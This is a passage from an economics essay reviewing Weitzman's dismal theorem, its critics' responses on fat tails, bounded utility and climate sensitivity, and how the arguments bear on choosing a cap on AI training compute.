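For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, people would give up 33% of consumption if λ is 100 and 83% if λ is 1,000. Weitzman printed only the 83% figure, but the formula for both follows from his equations.

| Probability removed (q) | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
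|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

The product qλ is the expected loss from the catastrophe. People would pay almost that amount when it is small, but less when it is large, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last and they cannot pay more than they have. In 2011, Weitzman tried a simpler calculation that ignores this limit, multiplying a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe by 200 years of income to get a payment of ten years' income. The formula gives 91% of consumption with the same inputs.

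These percentages come from a model with a single period and no discounting, and since λ counts years of consumption, they are most naturally read as shares of one year's consumption. Spreading the payment over decades would make it easier to bear. The percentages also hold only if the payment removes the whole risk, which a compute cap probably would not do. If a policy lowers the probability from q₁ to q₂, the formula still works with (q₁ − q₂)/(1 − q₂) in place of q. For λ = 1,000, people would pay 91% to remove a 1% risk entirely and 90% to reduce it to 0.1%. The payment therefore depends mostly on λ and on how much risk the policy removes.

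### Weitzman's climate numbers

Weitzman estimated the probability of catastrophic warming by roughly combining published estimates of climate sensitivity. In 2007 he used 18 studies and put the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C at about 5%, and above 8°C at about 2%. In 2009 he used 22 studies, which on average gave a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C, and he took the chance of one above 10°C to be about 1%.

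Weitzman then allowed for the carbon dioxide and methane that warming would release from thawing permafrost and other soils. With no feedback, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks raise this to 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures their combined strength, so a sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a g of about 0.83. He cited a study by Margaret Torn and John Harte which suggested that the released gases would add about 0.067 to g. This raises 7°C of warming to about 11.5°C, and 10°C to 22.6°C. Rounding down, he arrived at what he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" of a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C within two centuries or so, if governments only gradually strengthened their response.

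Scientists have since narrowed the standard range, which leaves out these slower releases. In 2007 the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered 2 to 4.5°C likely, with a best estimate of 3°C. In 2021 it kept the best estimate but narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, and considered 2 to 5°C very likely. That leaves about a 5% chance of more than 5°C. Weitzman's average of studies had put the 5% level at 7°C, so his calculation would start from a thinner tail if repeated today.

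Recent work still disagrees about the details of climate sensitivity. *Estimating Earth's Temperature Response with Transformed and Augmented OLS* (2026) estimates it at below 3°C from 165 years of observations, although the method treats every relationship as linear and the climate takes centuries to settle. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) calls sensitivity a central uncertainty in climate projection and notes a larger spread among the CMIP6 generation of climate models.

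Learning about the tail may be especially slow. In the simulations in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025), observations could pin down a low climate sensitivity by the end of the century, but could not efficiently pin down a high one even after 80 more years. This fits Weitzman's view that data provide less information about the extremes of a distribution than about its middle.

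A fat tail in temperature is also not enough to make the expected loss large. In his 2011 article, Weitzman examined a standard formula for climate damage, in which 10°C of warming costs only 19% of world output. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss leaves output at 44 times today's level instead of 55 times. People in that model are still far richer than today, so they never come close to D. He found this hard to believe. Other researchers had estimated that, after about 11 or 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where heat could kill a person within about six hours at least once a year. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, an analyst has to judge how much harm extreme warming would do as well as how likely it is.

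### Asteroids, modified crops and runaway computers

If the theorem applied to every imagined catastrophe, it could justify blocking almost any new technology. Weitzman acknowledged this problem and proposed judging each case by how much people know about the tail. Evidence from experience raises n, and prior knowledge, such as a good theoretical reason to expect limited harm, raises k. When n + k is large relative to λ, an ordinary calculation that cuts off the tail should be accurate enough. Exposure also matters, because a disaster that can affect only one part of society's wealth can cause only limited losses, whereas climate change could affect all of it at once.

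An asteroid impact is a case with a large n. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to estimate the probability of a large impact fairly precisely. An impact of a size that occurs once in a hundred million years has about a two-in-a-million chance of happening within two centuries, which is thousands of times smaller than the 1% that Weitzman assigned to more than 20°C of warming.

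Weitzman relied on a large k for genetically modified crops. Some people feared that engineered genes would escape into the wild and devastate ecosystems. He replied that natural selection has already tested countless genetic combinations over millions of years, so a crop with traits that suit farmers is unlikely to outcompete the wild plants that survived. Breeders can also add genes that stop the crop from reproducing. He concluded that a disaster from modified crops was extremely unlikely, while a climate disaster was "only" very unlikely.

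Climate change did badly on both counts. Humanity was adding greenhouse gases at a rate that might be unprecedented in the Earth's history, so there was little experience to draw on and no good theoretical limit on the result. Waiting to learn more would not help much either, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time. According to estimates Weitzman cited in 2011, if concentrations peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the level would still be about 650 a century later.

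The test is looser than the theorem behind it. For any finite n + k, the price still becomes infinite as λ grows, so a large n + k helps only someone willing to limit λ. Nobody can really convert an argument about natural selection into a value of k. Weitzman admitted that his ranking of catastrophes might be little more than "raw intuition". Still, he gave reasons that a critic can examine, whereas there are no such reasons for ignoring every probability below an arbitrary level.

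Weitzman listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems" as catastrophic risks that might rival climate change. He thought their existence was no reason to neglect the climate. He also thought each might deserve its own analysis, but he never carried one out for computers.

### Does AI pass the test?

Exposure is the easiest part to judge, since an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nothing unaffected. Very little direct evidence exists about how such a catastrophe might happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with fields where people know what could go wrong. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. Climate scientists can measure temperatures and sea levels. Many possible harms from the most advanced AI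 have never occurred, and analysts may not have imagined some of them. This problem goes beyond having few observations (a small n), because people in Weitzman's model at least know which quantity they are observing.

Years of AI use without a catastrophe provide some evidence, but mostly about the systems people have already used. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The result is reassuring about that model and those teams, but it is weak evidence about much more capable systems. Similarly, if nobody has yet trained a system beyond 10^27 FLOP, safe training runs below that level make it less likely that the danger begins there, but provide little evidence about larger runs. Weitzman's theorem assumes that all the observations come from one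 unchanging process, and he thought his conclusion would apply more strongly if the process were changing.

Prior knowledge could make up for missing data, as Weitzman thought it did for modified crops. But AI has no obvious equivalent of natural selection's long record, because nature has not tested systems more capable than people. Carpenter and colleagues propose to build some of this knowledge deliberately. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, where the government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect their proposed exercise to moderate both excessive pessimism and complacency. In Weitzman's terms it might raise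 k, although underwriters' estimates for something that has never happened still depend largely on judgement.

By Weitzman's test, AI looks at least as troubling as climate change did in 2009, but the theorem applies differently to the two cases. His climate model has an uncertain multiplier that turns emissions into damage of any size. Human extinction is a single outcome, and no greater loss of life is possible, so people mainly need to know its probability, q, and how much they would give up to avoid it, λ. If both numbers are finite, w = qλ/(1 + qλ) is finite and does not depend on the shape of the tail. The tail would still matter for disasters short of extinction, such as a lasting collapse of the world economy. But a large enough λ can justify an enormous sacrifice to avoid extinction even if every tail is thin.

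## 2009 to 2015: whether an infinite expected loss selects a policy

Weitzman's theorem gives a price for one sure unit of future consumption, but it does not compare climate policies. The climate economist Nordhaus objected that it contains no policies. To choose a policy, people need to know how the expected loss changes with the policy, and they may not know this even if they know that the expected loss is infinite.

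Nordhaus gives the example of asteroids. Suppose the worst impacts are so bad that they make the expected loss infinite, but no policy could prevent them. People might still have to decide whether to pay for a system that deflects smaller asteroids. The largest ones will hit or miss the Earth whatever they decide, so the infinite expected loss doesn't affect the best policy, which depends on what the system costs and how much damage the smaller ones would do.

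The usual formula cannot compare the options, because it gives an infinite expected loss both with and without the system, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Comparing the options outcome by outcome avoids this problem. If a giant asteroid strikes, the disaster is the same under both options, so that loss cancels before anyone adds up the losses.

A policy could also remove the fat tail. In Nordhaus's version of the climate model, a fully effective policy prevents all warming, so the uncertain multiplier no longer matters. If the expected loss is infinite without the policy and finite with it, the policy is worth any finite cost. Most real policies reduce a danger without eliminating it.

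### Why only the first unit has an infinite price

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, treated an infinite price for a sure unit as equivalent, for his purposes, to being willing to give up all output. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, showed that the two are not equivalent. They found that even where Weitzman's price applies, society should devote only a finite amount to protection. The economist Larry Karp had made a similar objection in 2009.

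Only the first small amount of protection has infinite value, because without it people might end up with almost nothing. Once they are sure of having something, however little, the next unit of protection has a finite value.

A simple gamble like Karp's shows how much difference this makes. Suppose future consumption will either equal today's or fall to zero, and people can set aside some of today's consumption and be certain of having it later. With η = 2 and no discounting, the first unit set aside has infinite value at every probability in the table.

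| Probability that future consumption is zero | Best share of today's consumption to set aside |
|---|---|
| 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 3% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.06% |

The best share is never more than half, because with a larger share, people in the future would be sure of having more than people today had left. Discounting at 1% a year for a century lowers the best share in the first row from 22% to 13%, about as much as cutting the probability of disaster from 5% to 1%. Karp used this kind of comparison to dispute the claim that catastrophic risk makes the discount rate unimportant.

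Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, gives a short general proof. Let a be the share of today's consumption that people set aside, and let U′ be the value of an extra unit of consumption. The net value of setting aside a little more is

G(a) = β · average of U′(C + a) − U′(1 − a)

At a = 0, G is infinite, because Weitzman's theorem makes the average infinite. At a = 1, G is minus infinity, because people today have nothing left. In between, G is finite and falls continuously as a rises, since each further unit becomes less valuable in the future and more valuable today. G therefore equals zero at exactly one value of a, which is the best amount to set aside. So the theorem implies that people should set something aside, but it doesn't require them to give up everything.

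### When protection might fail

The proof assumes that people can send consumption into the future with certainty. Millner thought this unrealistic for climate change, because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that a catastrophe remains conceivable under many policies.

Millner therefore modelled spending that changes the probabilities of future outcomes without guaranteeing any of them. The expected loss may be finite at every level of spending, in which case there is an ordinary best policy. It may be finite only above some minimum level, and the best policy then has to lie above that minimum. If it is infinite at every level, the usual calculation has no solution.

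To find out which of these applies, Millner compared how fast the harm grows with how fast its probability falls. Suppose that at very high temperatures T, consumption falls in proportion to T^(−γ), where a larger γ means that damage rises more steeply. With η above 1, the loss of utility grows as T^(γ(η−1)). Suppose also that the probability density of warming falls as T^(−r), where r may depend on a because protection may thin the tail. Multiplying the two gives the contribution of each temperature to the expected loss, T^(γ(η−1)−r). The sum of these contributions is finite only if the exponent is below −1, so the condition is

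r(a) > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Millner took r from a model of climate sensitivity by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker. Feedbacks multiply warming by 1/(1 − g), so extreme sensitivities come from values of g very close to 1. In the model, the chance that g lies within a small distance of 1 is roughly proportional to that distance. Halving the distance doubles the sensitivity, so the chance of exceeding a very high sensitivity halves each time the sensitivity doubles. This is a Pareto tail with an index of 1, which corresponds to r = 2.

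| Steepness of damage (γ) | With r = 2, the expected loss is finite if | With η = 2, the expected loss is finite if |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as in Nordhaus's DICE model | η is below 1.5 | r is above 3 |
| 6.7, Weitzman's later estimate | η is below 1.15 | r is above 7.7 |

Nordhaus's model also uses η = 2, for which the condition fails at both values of γ. Millner applied the condition to a policy that lets carbon dioxide settle at twice its pre-industrial level. If γ is 2 and η is above 1.5, the expected loss under that policy is infinite. If a stricter policy would make the expected loss finite, the best policy must keep carbon dioxide below that doubled level.

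But a stricter policy may not make the expected loss finite. In the Roe and Baker model, the fat tail comes from uncertainty about feedbacks, which remains however little carbon dioxide people add. A policy that halves the eventual warming halves the chance of passing any given extreme temperature, but r is still 2, so the expected loss is still infinite. Millner concluded that, if the model is right, r stays at 2 unless policy exactly cancels the extra heating, which he thought virtually impossible on any reasonable timescale.

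These figures describe eventual warming, and the highest sensitivities take the longest to have their full effect. In a simple model that Roe suggested to Millner, warming at any given date has an upper limit, however high the sensitivity, so the temperature at that date has no fat tail. Millner thought the problem remained, because the limit keeps rising with time and standard damage formulas implausibly imply that people would still be consuming something at a temperature that boils blood. If consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, warming could eventually get there. Any positive probability of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite when η is at least 1, even if every tail is thin.

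Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2011), in *Climate Policy Under Fat-Tailed Risk*, looked for the effect in a version of DICE. They gave the model 1,000 possible values of climate sensitivity between 0 and 25°C and calculated the carbon tax that was best on average across all of them. Many earlier studies had found the best tax for each value separately, which does not help someone who has to choose a tax without knowing the sensitivity. Hwang and colleagues then widened the spread of values step by step, expecting the best tax to rise faster and faster if the theorem applied. The tax rose without accelerating, and raising the upper limit on sensitivity to as much as 500°C hardly changed the main results.

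This is decent evidence that unlimited spending is not optimal in DICE, but weaker evidence about the theorem, because a model with 1,000 possible values always has a finite average and DICE also assumes fairly mild damage. Slow warming probably helps explain why even a sensitivity of 500°C made so little difference.

David Anthoff and Richard Tol used a different climate model, FUND, in a paper with the same main title, *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk*. With η = 1 and a discount rate of 1%, the tax that maximised expected welfare was $120 per tonne of carbon in 2010. But they found signs that expected welfare was finite only because they had run the model a finite number of times, since a finite set of runs always has a finite average, even when the underlying distribution does not.

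### Comparing policies with a moving cutoff

When every policy has an infinite expected loss, analysts can still compare policies by leaving out the most extreme outcomes, finding the best policy, and then repeating the analysis with fewer outcomes left out. Nordhaus uses a building code as an example. Suppose officials ignore earthquakes with less than a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and decide to ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01%, and so on. Often the distance hardly changes, because rarer earthquakes do more damage but not enough to alter the rule. But if the tail is fat enough, the distance might grow to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without ever settling. In that case, Nordhaus says, there is no best policy.

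Millner applies the same method to climate policy in a footnote, and credits Karp with bringing the issue to his attention. Suppose the expected loss is infinite at every level of protection. A cutoff at some maximum temperature makes it finite, so there is an ordinary best level of spending. At that level, the expected benefit of a little more protection equals the value of the consumption given up for it. As the cutoff rises, that benefit grows without limit. The value of a unit of consumption today is finite unless consumption is zero, so the best level of spending approaches a = 1, where people give up everything. Millner concludes that if any policy is best in the long run, it must be this one.

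In Millner's formulas, the expected loss can be infinite only when η is above 1. In that case, zero consumption today is also infinitely bad, so a = 1, which leaves no consumption today, does worse than any less extreme policy at every cutoff. Any policy with a below 1 does worse than a slightly stricter one once the cutoff is high enough. The method therefore favours policies ever closer to maximum protection, but with these assumptions there is no best policy.

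Hwang and colleagues raise a related practical objection. Growing enough food and moving it to cities requires fossil fuels, so ending their use within 50 days would cause widespread starvation. The losses from cutting emissions extremely fast may also be unlimited, and people know more about them than about the damage from climate change. An analyst who counted only these losses could use Weitzman's argument to oppose rapid cuts.

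Weitzman did not recommend such cuts, and wrote in his reply to Nordhaus that his ideas did not necessarily support people who wanted extremely radical changes almost immediately. He objected to false precision. He thought the difference in expected welfare between 500 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide could matter for policy, but that a calculation with a fat tail might not estimate it with reasonable precision. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus agreed that tail events need careful analysis, but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

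### The three cases for a compute cap

None of these economists was writing about AI, so applying Millner's cases to a compute cap goes beyond his paper. In the formula T(x) = K(x) + L · F(x), the size of the catastrophe enters through the average loss L. If L is finite, every cap has a finite total cost and the calculation gives a best cap, which may be strict or loose.

If L is infinite, the expected loss is finite only for caps at which F(x) is exactly zero, meaning that no permitted system could cause the catastrophe. Suppose this is true of every cap up to 10^22 FLOP, but no higher. Those caps all have an expected loss of zero, and the best is the loosest, 10^22 FLOP, because it forgoes the least benefit. The calculation therefore rules out looser caps but gives no reason to choose a stricter one.

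But this requires complete certainty, because anyone who allows even a 1 in 10^30 chance of catastrophe at 10^22 FLOP has to look for a lower cap. There may be no cap low enough, since some risk could remain under any cap, either from systems that companies have already trained or from a government that trains in secret. If so, the expected loss is infinite under every cap.

| Average loss (L) | Probability of catastrophe (F) | What the calculation gives |
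|---|---|---|
| Finite | Any | An ordinary best cap |
| Infinite | Exactly zero below some cap | A minimum strictness |
| Infinite | Above zero under every cap | No ranking, or the strictest cap if analysts use a moving cutoff |

The moving cutoff can produce the collapse onto the strictest available cap. Suppose an analyst counts every loss above some level M as exactly M, which makes the average loss a finite number, L(M). Tightening the cap from y to x is then worthwhile if

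L(M) · [F(y) − F(x)] > K(x) − K(y)

The right-hand side is the extra benefit forgone, which does not depend on M. If the stricter cap lowers the probability at all, the left-hand side grows without limit as M rises, so the stricter cap is the better choice once M is large enough. Millner's problem with a = 1 need not arise here, because a strict cap would forgo future systems but leave people with most of what they have now, and so is not infinitely bad in itself.

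The cutoff may have to be extremely large before this happens. If the loss in the opening example with three caps has a Pareto tail with an index of 1, the loose cap stays best until the cutoff reaches about 10^43. The strict cap becomes best only at about 10^289, even though it forgoes a benefit of only 10 in the same units. As with Weitzman's 1,000 observations, the result depends on losses too large to have any physical meaning.

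The collapse also depends on F continuing to fall as the cap gets stricter. Like Nordhaus's giant asteroid, a catastrophe caused by a system that already exists happens under every cap, so it cancels when caps are compared. If all the remaining risk below 10^22 FLOP is of this kind, tightening the cap further doesn't reduce the risk, and the loosest cap with that level of risk is best.

The argument for a strict cap also requires the forgone benefits to be finite. If the systems that a cap forbids would have prevented some other extinction, perhaps from a pandemic, then K contains an unlimited loss too, and the argument can support either tighter or looser limits, as Hwang and colleagues found for fossil fuels. If both extinctions are equally bad and the analyst uses the same cutoff for both, then relaxing the cutoff eventually favors the cap with the lowest total probability of extinction,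 which may not be the strictest one.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even when every expected loss is finite, judging each catastrophe separately can give the wrong answer. Weitzman had suggested that each catastrophe on his list might deserve its own analysis. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that society should not necessarily prevent all of them, even if preventing each one on its own would be worth more than it costs.

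In one of their examples, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption at that date, so together they would leave a quarter of it. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the later date. With η = 2 and no discounting, welfare is minus the sum of 1/C over the two dates.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
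|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

If preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, people facing both do best by preventing one and accepting the other. They would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent one of them. Once they have done so, the other is less harmful, because it would reduce consumption to a half instead of a quarter. Preventing it is then worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than the cost.

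Martin and Pindyck give another example in which starting with the most valuable project is a mistake. Preventing the first of three catastrophes is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Preventing each of the other two is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. The best choice is to prevent the two cheaper ones and leave the first, even though the first is the one to prevent if people can prevent only one. Preventing all three is better than preventing only the first, but worse than preventing the other two.

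The reason is that the costs compound. Each project takes a share of what the earlier ones left, and a further sacrifice hurts more when people are poorer. This effect can be decisive for large projects. It disappears when η = 1, so each catastrophe can be evaluated separately. When η is very high, people should prevent exactly one catastrophe, provided that preventing at least one is worth more than it costs.

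The same reasoning applies to policies that only reduce a risk, as a compute cap probably would. Martin and Pindyck find that halving the likelihood of a catastrophe is worth more than half as much as eliminating it. If eliminating it is worth 50% of consumption and η is 2, halving it is worth 33%. A cap is therefore worth more when people face other unprevented dangers and η is above 1, but its cost is harder to bear when they are already giving up a lot to prevent other dangers.

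Martin and Pindyck's formulas work only if expected welfare is finite. If two catastrophes each had an infinite expected loss, preventing one would still leave an infinite total, so analysts would need a moving cutoff or some other rule to decide which to prevent.

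## 2009 to 2021: bounding the loss and measuring the tail

Most of Weitzman's critics thought expected welfare was finite. Some said he had chosen the wrong utility function, because no outcome is infinitely bad. Others doubted that extreme losses were as likely as he had assumed.

### Ten trillion dollars for an asteroid

Nordhaus used another asteroid example to criticize the utility function. Suppose an asteroid has a tiny chance of hitting the Earth and leaving nobody anything to consume, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. In Weitzman's original function with η above 1, any chance of zero consumption is infinitely bad, so people would pay the $10 trillion whether the probability was 10^-10, 10^-20 or 10^-1,000,000. Nordhaus found this unrealistic and proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for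 posterity*, had also concluded that even human extinction does not merit infinite negative utility.

A finite λ limits how much people would pay, but the amount depends on how large λ is. If λ is 1,000 and the probability is 10^-10, the earlier formula w = qλ/(1 + qλ) gives a payment of one ten-millionth of a year's consumption, or $10 million for a world that consumes $100 trillion a year. With the same λ, the full $10 trillion would be worth paying only if the probability were above about 1 in 9,000. But with a λ of a billion, people would pay about $9 trillion even at 10^-10.

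### A ceiling on the value of consumption

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) limited the value of an extra unit of consumption, which determines the price in Weitzman's theorem. In his simple climate model, warming of T degrees leaves a share 1/(1 + T) of consumption. With η = 2, the value of an extra unit is (1 + T)², so 10°C of warming multiplies it by 121. Pindyck compared a thin-tailed exponential distribution of warming with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, both of which give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. Without the limit, the average value of an extra unit is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto.

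He then assumed that the value stops rising at some level of warming. The table applies his formulas to five such levels. The last two are absurdly high, but they leave the same minimum consumption as Weitzman's model does for λ = 100 and λ = 1,000.

| Warming at which the value stops rising | Consumption left | Highest value of an extra unit | Average value, thin tail | Average value, fat tail |
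|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 14% | 49 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 9% | 121 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 6% | 256 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 1% | 10,000 | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1,000°C | 0.1% | 1 million | 13.0 | 298 |

With the ceiling at 6°C, protection is worth more under the thin tail, because the exponential distribution gives moderate warming a higher probability (36% for at least 2°C, against 23% under the fat tail). With the ceiling at 10°C, a level of warming Pindyck thought certain to be catastrophic, the two averages are almost equal. So the shape of the tail hardly matters if nothing gets worse after a loss of 90% of consumption. Pindyck also let the value jump to a multiple at the ceiling to account for the loss of future generations. Doubling the value at 10°C raises the thin-tailed average to 13.5 and the fat-tailed average to 17.8.

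In his 2009 reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman repeated his warning that removing the infinity would leave a large number that depended on obscure details of how it was removed. The fat-tailed column, which rises from 9 to 298 as the ceiling moves, supports him, while the thin-tailed column stays close to 13. Weitzman also pointed out that Nordhaus used constant relative risk aversion in all his own models. If economists cannot trust that function for extreme losses, Nordhaus's results also depend on an uncertain choice of function.

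### Smoother functions

Millner thought that a better utility function could avoid large numbers altogether. He took one from finance, in which the value of an extra unit is proportional to

(ν + C/η)^(−η)

If ν is zero, this matches Weitzman's C^(−η), apart from a constant. Any ν above zero keeps the value finite even when people have nothing. Millner tried the function with η = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution of log consumption. The price of a sure future unit fell by a factor of about 100 million as ν rose from 0.001 to 1, and changed little after that. He concluded that perfectly reasonable values of ν give a price of ordinary size.

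But those values imply odd preferences. With η = 4 and ν = 1, a person with nothing values an extra unit of consumption only 2.4 times as much as a person with today's average does. The ratio is 150 for ν = 0.1 and about 4 billion for ν = 0.001. So the price is stable only for values that make destitution a fairly mild misfortune, which seems hard to accept. For anyone who thinks destitution is much worse, the price still depends heavily on ν.

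In *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011) added uncertainty to a simplified version of DICE and used two utility functions that give finite answers with fat tails. Their results were more robust, in that reasonable changes to the inputs had little effect on the best policy. Greater uncertainty led to more investment but less spending on cutting emissions. This is probably because the random shock in their model multiplies output at every temperature, so cutting emissions does not reduce the shock and saving is better insurance against it.

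Even if the price is high, remote possibilities may not affect the choice of policy. Millner cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, which shows that if utility is bounded and one policy is better than another, events below some small probability cannot reverse the ranking, whatever happens in them. He concludes that with any bound on utility, however distant, the dismal theorem no longer matters for policy choice.

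That seems too strong, because the probability in the theorem depends on the bound. Suppose one policy is better by 1 unit of utility, and the best and worst outcomes are a million units apart. Then only events with a probability below one in two million are sure to be irrelevant, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction could still change which policy is better. If the bound on L is high, the strictest compute cap may still be the best one. Philosophers raised other objections to bounded utility in their debate about fanaticism.

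### From one person to a whole society

Nordhaus had also argued that societies cannot be willing to pay enormous sums to avoid a catastrophe, because they spend little on defence against asteroids. Millner replied that a whole society may value a catastrophe very differently from the people who set such budgets. He gave an example in which society as a whole regards an outcome as infinitely bad even though no individual does.

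Each person in the example has the utility

−(v + C)^(−φ)

where φ measures how strongly the person dislikes low consumption. Because v is above zero, even zero consumption has a finite utility for everyone. All have the same consumption and the same v, but φ varies from person to person.

Suppose v = 0.1 and the share of people whose φ exceeds any level z is e^(−z). If consumption falls to 20% of today's level, a person with φ = 1 has a utility of −3.3, and a person with φ = 10 has a utility of about −170,000. About 1 person in 22,000 is at least as averse to low consumption as the person with φ = 10. As φ rises, utility falls faster than people become rarer, so the population's average utility is minus infinity. This happens whenever consumption is below about 27% of today's level. Any chance of consumption that low therefore makes society's expected welfare minus infinity, even without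 a fat tail.

The infinity requires endlessly many ever more extreme people, which no real population has. Among 8 billion people the total would be finite, although the single most risk-averse person would typically contribute about a sixth of it. The result also depends on how one compares people's utilities. If everyone's worst outcome counted as −1, the average could never fall below −1. Still, Millner's example weakens Nordhaus's argument about asteroid budgets, because a small group of decision-makers probably does not include the people who fear catastrophe most.

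Millner also objected that economists were ignoring changes in population. Weitzman's function gives the utility of an average person, but few people would survive a fall in consumption to near zero. Average utility also rises when a person with a miserable life is added to a population where everyone else is even more miserable. Millner preferred to subtract a fixed critical level from each living person's utility and add up the results, so that a new life improves the total only if its utility is above that level.

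With this method, a disaster that kills most people leaves few to suffer its effects. With η = 2, someone with 1% of today's consumption has a utility of −100. If only 1% of the population survives at that level, the total is −1 per person alive today, ignoring the critical level. In general, expected welfare is finite if population falls faster than C^(η−1) as consumption approaches zero, and Millner thought that starvation would make it fall much faster than that. The main loss from extinction is then the value of the future lives it prevents, which is finite if the number of those lives is finite but may be extremely large.

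### How fat the tail has to be

Other critics kept Weitzman's utility function and questioned the probabilities. Nordhaus worked out how fat the tail must be in a simple case. Suppose that as consumption approaches zero, its probability density falls in proportion to C^k, so that a larger k means a thinner tail. Utility near zero is proportional to −C^(1−η). Multiplying the two, as in Millner's calculation for temperatures, gives contributions to expected utility proportional to C^(k+1−η). Near zero, these have a finite sum only if the exponent is above −1, so the condition is

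k + 2 − η > 0

With k = 2 and η = 2, the left-hand side is 2 and expected utility is finite. If consumption lies between zero and today's level with density 3C², expected utility is −1.5. Excluding outcomes below 1% of today's consumption barely changes that figure.

With k = 1 and η = 3.5, the left-hand side is −0.5. For a density of 2C, expected utility is −14 if we leave out consumption below 1% of today's level, −158 if the cutoff is 0.01%, and −1,598 if it is 0.0001%. Each hundredfold reduction in the cutoff makes expected utility about ten times more negative, so without a cutoff it is minus infinity.

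Weitzman's price depends on the value of an extra unit of consumption, C^(−η), which rises faster than the loss of utility as consumption falls. The price is therefore finite only under the stricter condition k + 1 − η > 0. Nordhaus gave k = 1.5 and η = 2.5 as an example in which both quantities are finite, but those numbers meet only the first condition.

In Weitzman's model, the power-law tail applies to the *logarithm* of consumption. The density of consumption near zero is then roughly 1/C, which corresponds to k = −1 and fails both conditions for every η above 1. A power law in consumption itself produces only an exponential tail in log consumption, which is thin by the usual definition. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the power law holds for consumption or for its logarithm.

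Millner saw no good reason to prefer Weitzman's version, which depends on a particular prior for the spread s. He noted that maximum entropy, another standard method of representing ignorance, gives an exponential prior, which removes the power-law tail. That change alone would not make Weitzman's price finite, because exp(2s²) grows faster than any exponential or power of s.

### Evidence from past disasters

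Nordhaus looked for a limit on climate sensitivity in 400,000 years of data from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica, which show carbon dioxide and temperature rising and falling together. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this relationship overstates how much warming the gas causes and so gives an upper limit on sensitivity. Nordhaus suggested ignoring any sensitivity above about 12°C. Weitzman had already argued, in response to this kind of reasoning, that a limit on temperature does not set a comparable limit on the loss of welfare, which could be as large as the value of civilisation or of life on Earth.

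To study losses directly, Nordhaus collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and measured the change over every ten-year period, which gave 6,543 overlapping observations. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of them, and by more than half in 1.1%. The worst decline was in Liberia, where it fell 89% between 1984 and 1994. Wars and turmoil in the oil market caused most of the largest falls. Among 25 of the deadliest natural disasters in the period, only a 1978 earthquake in Iran coincided with one of the worst economic declines, and Nordhaus attributed that decline to the revolution.

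He then estimated how quickly larger declines become rarer. His exponent describes the chance that output falls below a given level, while k describes the density, so k should be one lower. The last two columns below include that adjustment.

| Declines included | Exponent (standard error) | Expected utility is finite if η is below | Weitzman's price is finite if η is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| All falls of at least 15% over ten years | 4.22 (0.16) | 5.2 | 4.2 |
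| 50 largest in a separate study of 24 richer countries | 3.87 (0.55) | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Falls of more than 70% | 2.36 (0.75) | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 largest over periods of 5 to 25 years | 2.31 (0.43) | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Nordhaus used the exponent itself as k. With k equal to 3, he concluded that Weitzman's price would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he thought was higher than economists normally observe. With the adjustment, the threshold for η falls to 3.

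With η = 2, every row still gives a finite result, but the last two do so only narrowly. Subtracting one standard error from 2.36 leaves 1.6, which would make the price infinite. Nordhaus acknowledged that the overlapping periods make his standard errors too small, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

A more serious problem is that the rest of the world could trade with every country in the data, send it aid or take in its refugees, and no country lost everything. The figures are decent evidence about wars and depressions, but they include nothing like extinction. Nordhaus concluded only that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", and he listed "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify careful attention to the tail.

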